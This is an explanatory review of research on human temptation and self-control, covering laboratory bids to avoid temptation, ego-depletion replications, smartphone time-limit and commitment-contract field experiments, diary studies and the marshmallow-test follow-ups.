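In Ek and Samahita's model, the button costs a student the money she expects to lose by having it there, plus a psychological cost, PC, which includes the effort of resisting and any shame at giving in. Only one of the two rounds would count for pay, so each lost answer cost 60 crowns on average. A winning bidder paid her own bid, which made it best to bid half of the button's total cost:

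bid = 30 × (answers expected without the button − answers expected with it) + PC / 2

The students stated how many correct answers they expected in each case. Ek and Samahita could not measure PC directly, so they asked students beforehand how tempted they expected to be, and afterwards whether the button had been easier or harder to ignore than expected.

Most of the students (73%) bid nothing, and the others bid an average of 26 crowns, about one euro. Four of the 277 students who faced the button pressed it. About 23% had bid more than the button cost them in lost earnings, while fewer than 5% had bid less. After allowing for psychological cost, Ek and Samahita still classed 17% as overbidding. The main reason seems to be pessimism. Students who bid something and then faced the button had estimated, on average, a 15% chance that they would press it, but only 1.5% did.

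Students who thought they were more likely to give in bid more, as did those who expected to feel more tempted. Once Ek and Samahita accounted for the predicted chance of giving in, expected temptation no longer made a significant difference. They conclude that people paid mostly out of fear of giving in, though they admit that they didn't design the experiment to separate this fear from a wish to avoid the effort of resisting.

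Their own figures cast some doubt on that conclusion. The students expected surfing to cost them about 1.4 correct answers on average, and a 15% chance of that loss justifies a bid of only about 6 crowns. The average positive bid was four times as large. Even assuming very strong risk aversion lowers the share of students who bid more than their actual losses only from 23% to about 16%. The excess might reflect effort, shame or careless bidding. The button was also a weak temptation, since anyone could browse the internet after leaving, so the Brno experiment was unlikely to find that students would pay much to avoid having to resist it.

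*Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018) had used a similar dull task with a temptation that was harder to find elsewhere. Participants could give up earnings to read a story by someone else in the room about an incredible or strange event in their life. Before the task, they ranked three arrangements: having no access to the story, having the choice, and getting the story for certain. A person who is sure she will give in should rank no access first and the other two equally. In the menu model, a person who expects to resist with effort also ranks no access first, but she ranks having the choice above getting the story for certain.

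Between 23% and 36% of participants gave the second ranking, depending on how strictly Toussaert counted, and only 2.5% gave the first. But people who think they *might* give in would also give the second ranking, so Toussaert asked participants what they expected to do. Almost everyone with this ranking expected to resist. She then gave some of them the choice they had wanted to avoid, and only one read the story, compared with over 20% of the other participants. These results are stronger evidence than the dieters' bids that resisting temptation is a burden, although a ranking can't show how large the burden is. Participants also did worse at the task when the story was available, which might be another sign of the effort of resisting.

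The difference affects how many people benefit when a temptation disappears. Toussaert's example is a ban on smoking in public places. If temptation harms people only when they give in, the ban helps smokers who are trying to quit. If resisting is itself unpleasant, the ban also helps former smokers who would not have relapsed. Counting only relapses would miss that benefit.

### Binding oneself compared with holding out

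Bids measure how much people want a temptation removed, but not whether removing it works better than willpower. *Restricting Temptations* (Crockett, Braams and colleagues, 2013) compared the two directly, with 58 men in Cambridge and 20 in Amsterdam. The men rated pictures of women in lingerie and swimwear, then chose repeatedly between seeing a moderately liked picture immediately and a better-liked one after about four, seven or ten seconds. Every trial lasted 19 seconds whatever they chose, so choosing the immediate picture didn't end the experiment sooner.

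In the willpower condition, the lesser picture stayed available throughout the wait, so a man had to keep refusing it. In the precommitment condition, he could bind himself to waiting by removing it first. In a third condition, he could choose to wait but change his mind at any point. Many men did change their minds, more often when the wait was longer. In both cities, the men got the better picture more often when they could bind themselves than when they had to hold out or could change their minds. Removing the lesser picture was free, so the experiment shows that precommitment worked but not how much the men would have paid for it.

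Men who gave in most often in the willpower condition gained most from precommitment, with correlations of 0.62 in Cambridge and 0.50 in Amsterdam. These correlations may overstate the relationship, because Crockett and colleagues measured the gain against each man's average in the other conditions, including the willpower condition. A man who did badly in that condition had a lower baseline and more room to improve, which would produce some correlation even if precommitment had no special value for impulsive people.

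The Amsterdam participants made their choices in a brain scanner. When they held out against temptation, areas associated with inhibiting impulses were more active, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Choosing to bind themselves was associated with activity further forward, in an area linked to comparing future courses of action. This suggests that the two strategies differ in kind, but the study had 20 participants and waits of a few seconds, whereas decisions to lock up savings or give up smoking concern months or years.

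These experiments don't explain why resisting temptation is unpleasant. In *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2013) proposed that it is unpleasant because people generally dislike mental effort. They gave 50 Princeton students a task that involved no temptation. On each trial, a student picked one of two patterned targets, which revealed a coloured number. The colour determined whether she had to judge if the number was odd or even, or if it was above or below five. One target usually kept the same rule from trial to trial, while the other usually switched it, which takes more concentration. The experimenters didn't mention this difference, but students drifted towards the easier target.

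People who avoided the harder target most also reported less self-control in everyday life (a correlation of −0.38). In a separate task, they more often chose a smaller gift card immediately over a larger one weeks later (−0.49). Kool and colleagues argue that these links count against a rival view that the only drawback of self-control is the pleasure one gives up, since choosing between number tasks involves no such pleasure. They also found that brain areas that earlier studies had linked to self-control overlapped with areas linked to avoiding mental effort.

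The correlations fit the idea that self-control is unpleasant because it takes effort, but they can't establish it. A student who was bored by the whole session might have chosen easy targets and quick gift cards without finding self-control any harder than other people do. Raio and Glimcher's finding that people who had been dieting longer bid slightly less to remove the food also has more than one possible explanation. Practice may make resisting easier, or people who find it hard may abandon their diets early.

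### Whether willpower runs down with use

Psychologists introduced the theory of ego depletion in 1998. The theory holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. This is a stronger claim than that self-control is unpleasant, since effort can be unpleasant without using anything up. If it is right, people should pay more to escape a temptation the longer they have been resisting it.

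*Temptation at Work* (Bucciol, Houser and Piovesan, 2013) reported a typical result in support of the theory. Sixty people in Copenhagen counted how often players in a film passed a ball, before and after a ten-minute interval. During the interval, some watched a funny video, while others could hear it but were told not to press the button that would play it. The average error fell from 1.40 to 1.18 among those who resisted and from 2.01 to 0.91 among the viewers. Bucciol and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to the strain of resisting. But most of the difference in improvement comes from the viewers' larger error at the start, and the viewers had also enjoyed a break. The researchers acknowledge that the difference may have arisen because the video refreshed the viewers, not because going without it tired the others.

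Larger tests have found much less evidence of ego depletion. Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* reports that 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on 2,141 people in 2016, and that the results cast doubt on whether the effect exists. Defenders of the theory, including the psychologist Kathleen Vohs, objected to the methods.

Vohs then led a larger test, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021). The team had specialists in depletion propose suitable tasks, and fixed the analysis before looking at the data. In 36 laboratories, 3,531 people did one of two experiments. In the first, they crossed out letters under easy or demanding rules and then worked on unsolvable puzzles while the experimenters measured how long they persisted. In the second, they wrote a story with or without awkward restrictions and then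 answered questions that required careful estimation.

People who had done the harder first task did worse on the second by 0.06 of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant. With that gap, a random person from the "depleted" group would do worse than a random person from the other group about 52 times in 100. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of roughly 0.30, the modest size the team had specified beforehand.

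This doesn't quite prove that the effect is zero. Vohs and colleagues had excluded 30% of participants under rules set in advance, and with everyone included the difference was 0.08 and statistically significant. An exploratory analysis also suggested that the effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) combined data from 1,775 people in 12 laboratories and found a significant difference of 0.10, which rose to 0.16 after excluding people who might have answered at random. Depletion may therefore exist, but in tasks like these it is too small to explain much about why people give in to temptation.

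Supporters have also revised the theory. *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* describes a tired person as saving her remaining energy but still having plenty to use if the reward is good enough, just as tired muscles can still produce full force for money. This brings the theory close to the view that people give in because holding out no longer seems worth it. Both views are consistent with the behavior of the dieters who ate nothing when $15 was at stake.

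However, if people become more protective of their energy as they use it, they should pay more to avoid temptation the longer they resist it. Raio and Glimcher's dieters spent half an hour beside food they wanted, and their average bids didn't rise. Some people's bids went up and others' went down. In the first study, the average was $1.47 before the food arrived and $1.58 afterwards. The dieters knew exactly when the session would end, which may have made it easier to hold out, and half an hour may be too short for bids to change.

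## Field experiments with voluntary commitment

In the laboratory, people bid to avoid temptations that would last an hour at most. In field experiments, researchers offer people commitment devices that last weeks or months, against temptations they already face at home or at work. The researchers can then see who accepts a device and whether it changes their behavior.

### Self-set limits on phone use

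In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied the temptation to use smartphone apps. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phone use. Each participant installed an app that recorded which apps they used. The researchers concentrated on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting. When the study began, the 1,933 people who went on to complete it were spending an average of 153 minutes a day on these six.

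A random 60% of participants could also set a daily time limit for any app on their phone. Changes took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some people could then extend their time at once, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and the rest couldn't extend it at all. Setting a limit was optional, and participants received no money for it.

About 89% of people who could set limits on their app use set a binding one at some point, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Over 12 weeks, they used the six apps for 22 minutes a day (16%) less than people who couldn't set limits. The limits they chose were tight enough to cut about 53 minutes a day, but people often extended them. They spent 12 more minutes a day on other apps, so their total phone time fell by only about ten minutes a day.

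The 89% figure overstates the demand for limits. Allcott and colleagues counted a limit as binding if it would have reduced a person's earlier use of at least one app on at least one day. Before the experiment, only 23% of participants had said they were moderately or very interested in setting limits. Allcott and colleagues then used surveys to guide participants through setting them, asking how much time they wanted to allow for each of the six apps and encouraging them to enter those figures. They expect that simply offering the limits would have had a smaller effect. But the guidance can't easily explain why people kept using the limits. Nine weeks after the last survey that guided them, their app use was still 19 minutes a day lower.

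After three weeks with the limits, participants chose between keeping them for another three weeks and receiving various sums of money. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the limits. About 58% would give up something, and 20% would give up more than $10. Only one participant in 500 would receive what they chose, so participants, like the dieters in the laboratory, had little financial reason to be exact. Still, people who set tighter limits or reported more signs of addiction tended to value the limits more, which suggests that the answers were not arbitrary.

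### The estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use

Allcott and colleagues also offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments ended, it stayed 19 minutes a day lower for three weeks and 12 minutes lower for the next three. The researchers conclude that social media use is habit-forming, since using it less made people use it less later.

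The 31% estimate combines the effects of the payments and the limits. In the researchers' model, a person with her phone in her hand acts as if each hour on it were worth γ (gamma) dollars more than she would have judged beforehand. They can't observe γ directly, but the payments show how strongly use responds to money. A payment of $2.50 an hour removed 56 minutes, so at that rate it would take $2.68 an hour to remove a full hour. In their first three weeks, the limits removed 24.3 minutes, which implies that

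γ = 2.68 × 24.3 / 60 ≈ $1.09 an hour.

A charge of $1.09 an hour would therefore bring people's use down to what they would have chosen in advance.

That accounts for a cut of about 24 minutes, and the model attributes the rest to habit. It treats a person's past use as a stock that makes her want to use the apps more. A fraction ρ (rho) of the stock survives each three-week period, and λ (lambda) measures how much a given stock adds to current use. From the way the effect of the payments faded, Allcott and colleagues estimate that ρ is about 0.30 and λ about 1.15. If temptation disappeared for good, the stock would shrink too, and daily use would eventually fall by

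24.3 / (1 − λρ / (1 − ρ)) ≈ 48 minutes,

which is 31% of the original 153.

Half of the estimate therefore depends on habit, which is its weakest part. If habits worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, which would not affect the estimate. They also suggest that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments, in which case the effect of the payments is a poor guide to what would happen without temptation.

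The calculation also assumes that the limits removed all temptation and did nothing else. Since people often extended their limits, some temptation probably remained, which would make the estimate too low. But if people set some limits because the survey encouraged them to, part of the 24 minutes is unrelated to temptation, and the estimate is too high. The model also assumes that each extra dollar an hour reduces use by the same amount and that habits fade at a constant rate. Allcott and colleagues tried other assumptions and mostly got larger estimates.

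The experiment supports a fall of about 16% in the use of six apps, while the 31% is a forecast of what would happen if people lost all temptation and had time to adjust. The forecast is larger than the reduction participants said they wanted. They wanted to cut Facebook more than any other app, and their average ideal reduction was 22%. However, they may have answered with their current habits in mind, and might have wanted to use the apps less once those habits had weakened.

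### Who benefited, and what the researchers recommend

Using the apps less made little difference to how people felt. Payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 of a standard deviation, and the limits raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.04. People concentrated better and were less easily distracted, but neither group reported a significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep because of their phones or using them for longer than intended. The experiment measured these effects after six weeks at most, so it can't show what a lasting change would do.

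Many participants also had little to gain. At the start, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. Across all the survey measures, people who had most wanted to restrict their use benefited two to three times as much as the others. The model suggests similar differences in overuse. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper published in June by the Hamilton Project at Brookings, reports that self-control problems add less than ten minutes of phone use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

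Because of these differences, they think tools people can choose may suit the problem better than uniform restrictions. Governments could require platforms and phone makers to build in better limits, to prompt people regularly to consider them, or to set default limits that anyone can change or turn off. They are less sure about banning young people from social media, as Australia has done for children under 16, because a ban on use may be no better than unregulated use. Their experiment also included nobody under 18.

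Another option is to prohibit particular design features, such as endless scrolling. But a feature may increase use either because people enjoy it or because it makes stopping harder. To distinguish the two, Allcott and colleagues propose asking whether users would keep the feature if they could decide in advance. In March 2026, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

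Under simplifying assumptions, Allcott and colleagues estimate that the loss from overusing social media is about $20 billion a year in the United States. They don't claim that social media makes people worse off overall, and they cite estimates that a single platform provides its users with value of between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

### Savings, smoking and drinking

Phone limits cost nothing, and most people could override them. Other field experiments have asked people to lock away savings or risk losing money.

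In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 randomly chosen clients a savings account that allowed no withdrawals until a date or balance the client had set. The bank made exceptions only for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves out of the area. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, yet 202 clients (28%) accepted the offer.

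After a year, average balances had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in a control group, a difference equal to 82% of starting balances. The estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. A minority of clients must have done most of the saving, because half of the new accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos. Ashraf and colleagues also sent marketers to encourage another group to save in their existing accounts. Average savings didn't differ significantly between this group and the clients offered the new account, but clients offered the account were about six percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all.

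Before offering the account, the researchers asked clients to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. Women who were impatient in the first choice and patient in the second were 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, although this result too is significant only at the 10% level. The pattern among men was much weaker. The result for women gives some support to the idea that people who expect to reverse their preferences want commitment. But a locked account also keeps money away from relatives, and some women may have opened one for that reason. Married women were no more likely than single women to open one, which counts against the idea that they were hiding money from their husbands. However, single women in the area often live with their extended families and may also have wanted to keep money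 from relatives.

Of the 62 clients who chose a target balance, only six reached it within a year, so the others still had no ordinary access to their savings. Another 110 accounts had reached their target date, and the owners of all but one left the money where it was. Some presumably valued the restriction, while others may have seen little point in withdrawing 100 pesos.

The same bank later tested a contract for people who wanted to stop smoking. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) had marketers approach 2,000 smokers in the street and offer the contract to 781 of them, chosen at random. Smokers who signed deposited at least 50 pesos (about $1) in an account that paid no interest, and they could add to it for six months. A bank employee visited most clients each week to collect deposits. At the end, clients took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money of those who passed and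 gave everyone else's to charity.

Only 83 smokers (11%) signed. The average client put $11 at risk, about a fifth of a month's income. Two-thirds failed to quit and lost their deposits. After a year, when no deposits were at stake, the researchers gave a surprise test to all the smokers they could find. Smokers who had received the offer were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on the assumptions made about people who weren't tested. The relative improvement is large, because about one in ten of the control group passed if everyone without a test result counts as a smoker.

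But the people who signed can't account for all of this effect. In the largest wave of the experiment, on the same assumption about missing results, 11.5% of the smokers offered the contract passed the surprise test, compared with 8.5% of the control group. Of the 515 smokers offered it, 49 signed, and about nine of those passed. Even if all nine quit only because they signed, they account for less than two of the three percentage points between the groups. The rest may be chance. Giné and colleagues also suggest that hearing about the contract may have encouraged people to quit without signing it.

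It is also unclear what helped those who did sign. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary from a research network that promotes randomised trials, notes that the effect may have come from the money at stake or from frequent contact with deposit collectors. When the bank offered the contract without deposit collectors, only about 4% of smokers signed. Two of the researchers disclosed ties to stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts online.

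Demand was stronger among 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. *Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach, 2019) reports a three-week experiment that paid a random group of drivers for being sober and paid others similar amounts unconditionally. Most drivers were willing to give up money to have their pay depend on sobriety. A driver could take the larger unconditional payment and still stay sober, so accepting less makes sense if he expects to drink without the incentive and would rather not.

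The incentives reduced daytime drinking, but drivers drank as much overall, presumably because they drank later in the day. Schilbach found no evidence that they worked more or earned significantly more, but they saved 50% more. If neither higher earnings nor less drinking explains the extra savings, drivers may have made more patient decisions about money when sober. In that case, helping someone with one temptation can make another easier to resist.

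### Contracts that fail or that people choose by mistake

A person who recognises her conflict can still choose a commitment that makes her worse off. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), the economist Anett John offered a commitment savings product to people on low incomes in the Philippines. Of those who accepted it, 55% defaulted and lost money. John attributes many of these defaults to partial foresight. The savers knew they had trouble saving but underestimated how much, so they chose contracts they couldn't keep, like the person in the earlier example whose penalty was too small to stop her.

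The smokers in the Philippines may have made the same mistake. Before hearing about the contract, 74% of those who later signed said they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who declined, but most of the signers didn't quit. Those who failed had usually stopped adding to their accounts early, so they lost about $5.50 on average, while those who succeeded had put about $22 at risk. Giné and colleagues also point out that a serious attempt to quit may make later success more likely even if it fails, so some smokers who lost their deposits may still have benefited.

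Other studies raise doubts about whether commitment works and whether the people who choose it want it. Bai and colleagues found little benefit from commitment for patients with high blood pressure. Carrera and colleagues found that some people who chose contracts to exercise more also chose contracts to exercise less. Someone who fears she will skip the gym has no obvious reason to want a contract to exercise less. At least some of these people must have chosen carelessly, misunderstood the offer or felt that the researchers wanted them to accept. If the researchers had offered only contracts to exercise more, they would have counted all of these people as seeking help with self-control.

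Allcott and colleagues give several reasons why this criticism applies less to their phone experiment. Carrera and colleagues' participants made a single choice about an unfamiliar contract, whereas phone users set limits repeatedly and kept them for 12 weeks. People who used the limits more also tended to show other signs of self-control problems, which was not the case in the exercise study. And many participants valued an offer of payment for cutting their phone use more highly than the money alone would justify. Using a method that Carrera and colleagues favour, Allcott and colleagues estimate even larger self-control problems from these valuations than from the limits.

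These are good reasons to think that many participants wanted the limits. They apply better to the people who kept their limits for months than to everyone who set one during a survey. The criticism applies more to the savings account and the smoking contract, which people accepted or declined once. Offering similar commitments to do less would have shown how many people accepted carelessly or out of politeness.

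### Why most people pay little or nothing

Phone limits were unusually popular. Most of the bank's clients turned down the savings account, and nine out of ten smokers turned down the contract. Even in the phone experiment, 42% of people would not give up anything to keep their limits.

Lack of foresight is one explanation, and the phone experiment measured it directly by asking people to predict their use. People without limits or payments underestimated their use by about six minutes a day, or 4%, although the researchers had just told them how much they had been using their phones. In the model, this means they underestimated their temptation by about a quarter. They foresaw most of it, so lack of foresight can explain only part of the low demand in that experiment. It may matter more for smoking, where people have to predict how they will cope with withdrawal.

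People may also refuse commitments because they value flexibility. Suppose that a locked savings account is worth 2 units a month to a woman because it stops her spending on impulse. She also thinks there is a one in ten chance each month that she will urgently need the money, and being unable to get it would do her 30 units of harm. The account's expected monthly benefit is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 units, and its expected harm is 0.1 × 30 = 3. She is right to refuse it, even though she has a real conflict between saving and spending and foresees it perfectly. This might partly explain why people accepted phone limits more readily than contracts that put a fifth of a month's income at risk.

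A delay can preserve some of this flexibility. If a woman reaches her limit and has to wait two minutes for more time, she can still use the app when she needs it, but the urge may pass while she waits. Because she is choosing for two minutes from now, her choice may also be closer to the one she would have made at breakfast. Most limits built into phones can be overridden at once, which makes them flexible but weak. Allcott and colleagues are studying how the different delays in their experiment affected people, and they consider the right length an open question.

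Some people have no conflict to solve. A smoker who doesn't want to stop gains nothing from a contract that penalises smoking, and a participant who uses her phone only as much as she wants to has no reason to pay for limits. Others have a conflict but lose little by it. In the simplest form of the phone model, the average loss from overuse is $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would give up for the limits, so someone who offers $4 may have judged the problem correctly. People who know they have a conflict and still refuse to pay may have cheaper solutions, such as leaving the phone in another room.

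These explanations don't fully account for the low demand for limits outside the experiment. When Allcott and colleagues began, only about 5% of their sample used an app to limit their phone use, yet most people who received the limits kept them for months. The researchers suggest that people may not know about the available tools or may find them too easy to evade, and that their volunteers may have been unusually keen on commitment. In their 2026 paper, they add that phone makers and platforms often bury the limits in settings menus, so people who would use them may never have to decide whether they want them.

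## Diary studies and long-term follow-ups of self-control

People settle most conflicts between long-term goals and short-term pleasure without a locked account or a contract from a researcher. Psychologists study how often these conflicts arise and how they end by using experience sampling, in which a device prompts people at random moments during the day to report what they want and what they are doing about it. People only have to remember the last half hour or so, rather than a whole week, but they still have to judge their own behaviour honestly.

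### A week of desires in Würzburg

For *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues collected reports from 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany. Their average age was 25, and nearly three-quarters were students. A handheld device signalled them seven times a day for a week, and they answered 92% of the signals. Each time, they said whether they had felt a desire in the past half hour. If so, they rated its strength and said whether they had tried to resist it, whether they had acted on it at least partly, and how much it conflicted with their other goals.

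Participants reported 7,827 desires, most often for food, sleep or drink. About 47% conflicted at least mildly with another goal, and 9% conflicted strongly. People tried to resist 42% of their desires. They acted on 17% of the desires they tried to resist and 70% of the rest, so they tried and failed to resist only about 7% of all their desires.

Sleep and leisure caused the most conflict, according to a Medical Xpress (2012) report on the same research. Hofmann attributed this to the tension between wanting to rest and having work and other obligations. The woman on the sofa has the opposite problem, because sleep is her long-term preference. An observer therefore can't tell from the activity alone whether a desire for sleep is the short-term or the long-term preference.

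The drop from 70% to 17% probably overstates what resistance achieves. Someone who turned down a biscuit at three o'clock and ate it at four could count as a success, and someone who had just eaten one may have been reluctant to say she had tried not to. But people were about as likely to resist strong desires as weak ones, so the drop didn't come from their choosing weak desires to resist. Hofmann and colleagues also compared each person's reports with that person's own average, so lasting differences between people, such as upbringing, can't explain the drop.

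Self-control also varied with circumstances. When people had drunk a lot of alcohol, they acted on 55% of the desires they tried to resist. People tried to resist a desire 28% of the time when others around them were already doing what they wanted to do, compared with 38% when nobody was.

### Meeting fewer temptations

Some people generally find self-control easier than others do. Psychologists call this lasting difference trait self-control and usually measure it by questionnaire. In the Würzburg study, people who scored well above average tried to resist about 35% of their desires, compared with 42% for people who scored well below, even after allowing for how much conflict they felt. When high scorers did resist, they were no more successful than low scorers.

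People with high trait self-control reported weaker desires and less conflict. They might have felt less guilty about the same desires, so Hofmann and colleagues asked 69 other people to rate how problematic each type of desire usually is. By these ratings too, the desires of people with high trait self-control were less problematic. This suggests that they avoid some temptations altogether, although the correlation is weak (−0.20).

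The psychologists Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht examined whether resisting temptation helps people reach their goals. According to the summary in *What's inside is all that counts?* (Bermúdez, Murray and colleagues, 2021), people who felt fewer temptations were more successful, but people who resisted more often were not.

This doesn't show that resisting temptation is useless. A student whose flatmates invite her out every evening has to refuse more often than one who lives alone, and she may get less work done even though each refusal helps her. The finding also doesn't explain why some people feel fewer temptations. They may have arranged their lives to avoid them. But a student who enjoys her subject will also be less tempted by a party, and she would probably do well whether or not she changed her surroundings.

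Habits are one way to meet fewer temptations. A meta-analysis by Denise de Ridder and others, cited by Hofmann and colleagues, concluded that trait self-control may work more through habits and routines than through resisting individual temptations.

Arranging one's surroundings can have a similar effect. Bermúdez and colleagues cite studies in which strategies of this kind, including help from other people, improved students' marks, reduced people's intake of high-calorie food and helped smokers quit. But they also cite evidence that purely mental strategies, such as thinking about a temptation differently, sometimes work just as well. *Self-control in daily life*, an experience-sampling study, found that different strategies were similarly effective and that using several at once was especially effective. However, diary studies may underrate the value of changing one's surroundings. If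 participants are asked about strategies only after they report a desire, the data leave out evenings when someone kept their phone in the kitchen and so never felt the desire to use it.

Most people seem to think of self-control as willpower. Bermúdez and colleagues asked 147 people to read about students who stayed in to study for a test. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the self-control of a student who resisted temptation by effort at 90 on average, and that of a student who used an app to block her phone at 76. In a second experiment, people judged mental strategies more effective and more advisable than strategies that relied on outside help. This may be another reason so few people use phone limits until someone offers them.

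### Enduring something unpleasant

Acting on a long-term preference sometimes means putting up with something unpleasant rather than giving up a pleasure. Someone who exercises after a hard day at work has to endure discomfort but may have no particular treat to resist.

Kruschwitz, Goschke and colleagues (2024), in *The role of anticipated emotions in self-control*, compared the two kinds of conflict. They showed 33 people 214 everyday situations, each with a possible action, such as going to a party when an important exam is coming up. Participants said whether they would do it, and afterwards rated its immediate and later consequences. The researchers counted an action as a temptation if the participant rated it as pleasant now but harmful later, and as something to endure if the participant rated it as unpleasant now but beneficial later.

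| Conflict | Average number per person | Share in which the person chose the long-term option |
|---|---|---|
| Enduring something unpleasant | 63 | 67% |
| Resisting a temptation | 50 | 44% |

The number of conflicts of each kind depends on which situations the researchers wrote, so it is weak evidence of how common each kind is in daily life. The success rates also reflect only what participants said they would do. Saying that one would go for a run is easier than going, and the study can't show whether the gap between 67% and 44% would remain if the run and the party were real.

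A much larger experience-sampling study gives a better idea of how common these conflicts are. *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts of Initiation, Persistence, and Inhibition* collected 41,461 reports from about 700 people, and 34% of the reports described a self-control conflict. People had trouble starting a task in 17.6% of reports, trouble sticking with one in 9.2%, and a temptation to resist in 7.1%. Conflicts over starting or continuing tasks were nearly four times as common as conflicts over temptations. More than half of the conflicts over starting a task involved academic goals, so the proportions may differ for people who aren't students.

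Being good at one kind of self-control may not make a person good at another. In *Decomposing Self-Control*, Steimke, Stelzel and colleagues (2016) had 116 people identify letters on a screen while trying to ignore disgusting, erotic or neutral pictures. How well people coped with one kind of picture didn't predict how well they coped with another. However, the measures were only moderately reliable, which makes any real relationship harder to detect. The task also required people to keep their eyes on a target for only a second or so, which is very different from persisting with a long task such as a tax return.

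### The marshmallow test and its follow-ups

Diaries cover days or weeks, so they can't show whether favouring long-term goals makes people better off over a lifetime. For decades, the best-known evidence that it does came from the marshmallow test. An experimenter showed a child a smaller and a larger treat, then left the room. The child could ring a bell at any time to get the smaller treat, or wait for the experimenter to return and get the larger one.

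Mischel and his colleagues later followed up some of the children, who had attended a nursery school at Stanford University. Those who had waited longer at about age four scored higher on the SAT, an American university entrance test, coped better with stress as adolescents and had a lower body mass index as adults. The correlations with SAT scores were strong, at 0.42 for the verbal part and 0.57 for the mathematical part, but they came from only 35 children. These children had been tested with the treats in view and without advice about how to wait. Children from a university community also have much in common, so it was unclear whether the result would apply to other children.

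*Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Watts, Duncan and Quan, 2018) used data on 918 children from a study that had recruited families at ten US sites. The children took the test at age four and a half, with a maximum wait of seven minutes. The researchers focused on 552 children whose mothers had not completed college. For these children, each extra minute of waiting predicted school achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at age 15.

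This correlation was about half as large as those in the original studies. It fell by another two-thirds once Watts and colleagues accounted for family background, early cognitive ability and the home environment. Most of the difference was between children who waited at least 20 seconds and those who didn't, so waiting longer seemed to add little. Links between waiting and behaviour at 15 were smaller still and rarely significant. In comments published by the World Economic Forum (2018), Watts said that teaching children to delay gratification without changing their broader abilities would probably have very small effects later on.

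In 2017 and 2018, the participants answered questions about their lives at age 26. Among the 702 with usable data, those who had waited longer had slightly more education (a correlation of 0.17) and a lower body mass index (−0.17). Waiting time didn't significantly predict earnings, debt, depression, drug use, risk-taking, impulsive behaviour or contact with the police.

Adjusting for demographic factors such as family income and the mother's education reduced the link with education from 0.17 to 0.04. Adjusting further for early development and the home environment weakened the link with body mass index to −0.07. In a separate analysis, children who waited the full seven minutes had a lower body mass index as adults even after every adjustment. But the researchers hadn't planned that analysis, and with so many outcomes to test, one significant result could easily be chance.

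More than half of the children waited the full seven minutes, so the test couldn't distinguish the fairly patient from the very patient, which might hide some benefits of patience. But the original Stanford participants, who had faced longer waits, also showed no detectable link between their performance and mid-life outcomes such as wealth. Mischel and Laibson were both on the team that reported this result. It applies to an unusually prosperous group, whose average net worth was $1.8 million.

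Critics have objected that adjusting for a child's test scores at four removes some of the benefit that researchers want to measure, because patience may have helped her learn and so raised those scores. This is a good reason to be cautious about the final figures for achievement at 15. The objection is weaker for education at 26, because most of the link between patience and education disappeared before researchers adjusted for the child's abilities, and a four-year-old's patience can't have caused her mother's education. However, parents may pass on patience as well as money, so adjusting for the mother's education could remove part of the effect of inherited patience.

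### When it is reasonable to stop waiting

A short wait doesn't always mean a lack of self-control. The psychologists Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable point out that giving up can be sensible when a person doesn't know how long the delay will be. If a child knows that the adult will return after 15 minutes, every minute she waits brings the treat closer, but if she doesn't know, the adult's continued absence may be a sign that the rest of the wait will be long.

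Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the adult will return within ten minutes, after five on average, or has been held up and will take an hour. At the start, she expects to wait

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 60 = 32.5 minutes.

A child who thinks the larger treat is worth a wait of 35 minutes should start waiting, then give up if ten minutes pass and nobody comes. By then she can infer that the adult has been held up and that 50 minutes remain. She changes her plan because the remaining wait now looks too long, so giving up isn't a preference reversal.

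A child taking the test may also doubt that the adult will keep the promise. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, children waited an average of 734 seconds out of a possible 900 under ordinary conditions. They waited 535 seconds in one condition involving failed commitments, and 394 seconds in another where the failed commitments had led to positive outcomes, so disappointment alone can't explain why they gave up sooner. A child's early home life may affect how far she trusts such promises, and could then affect both her score on the test and her later achievement.

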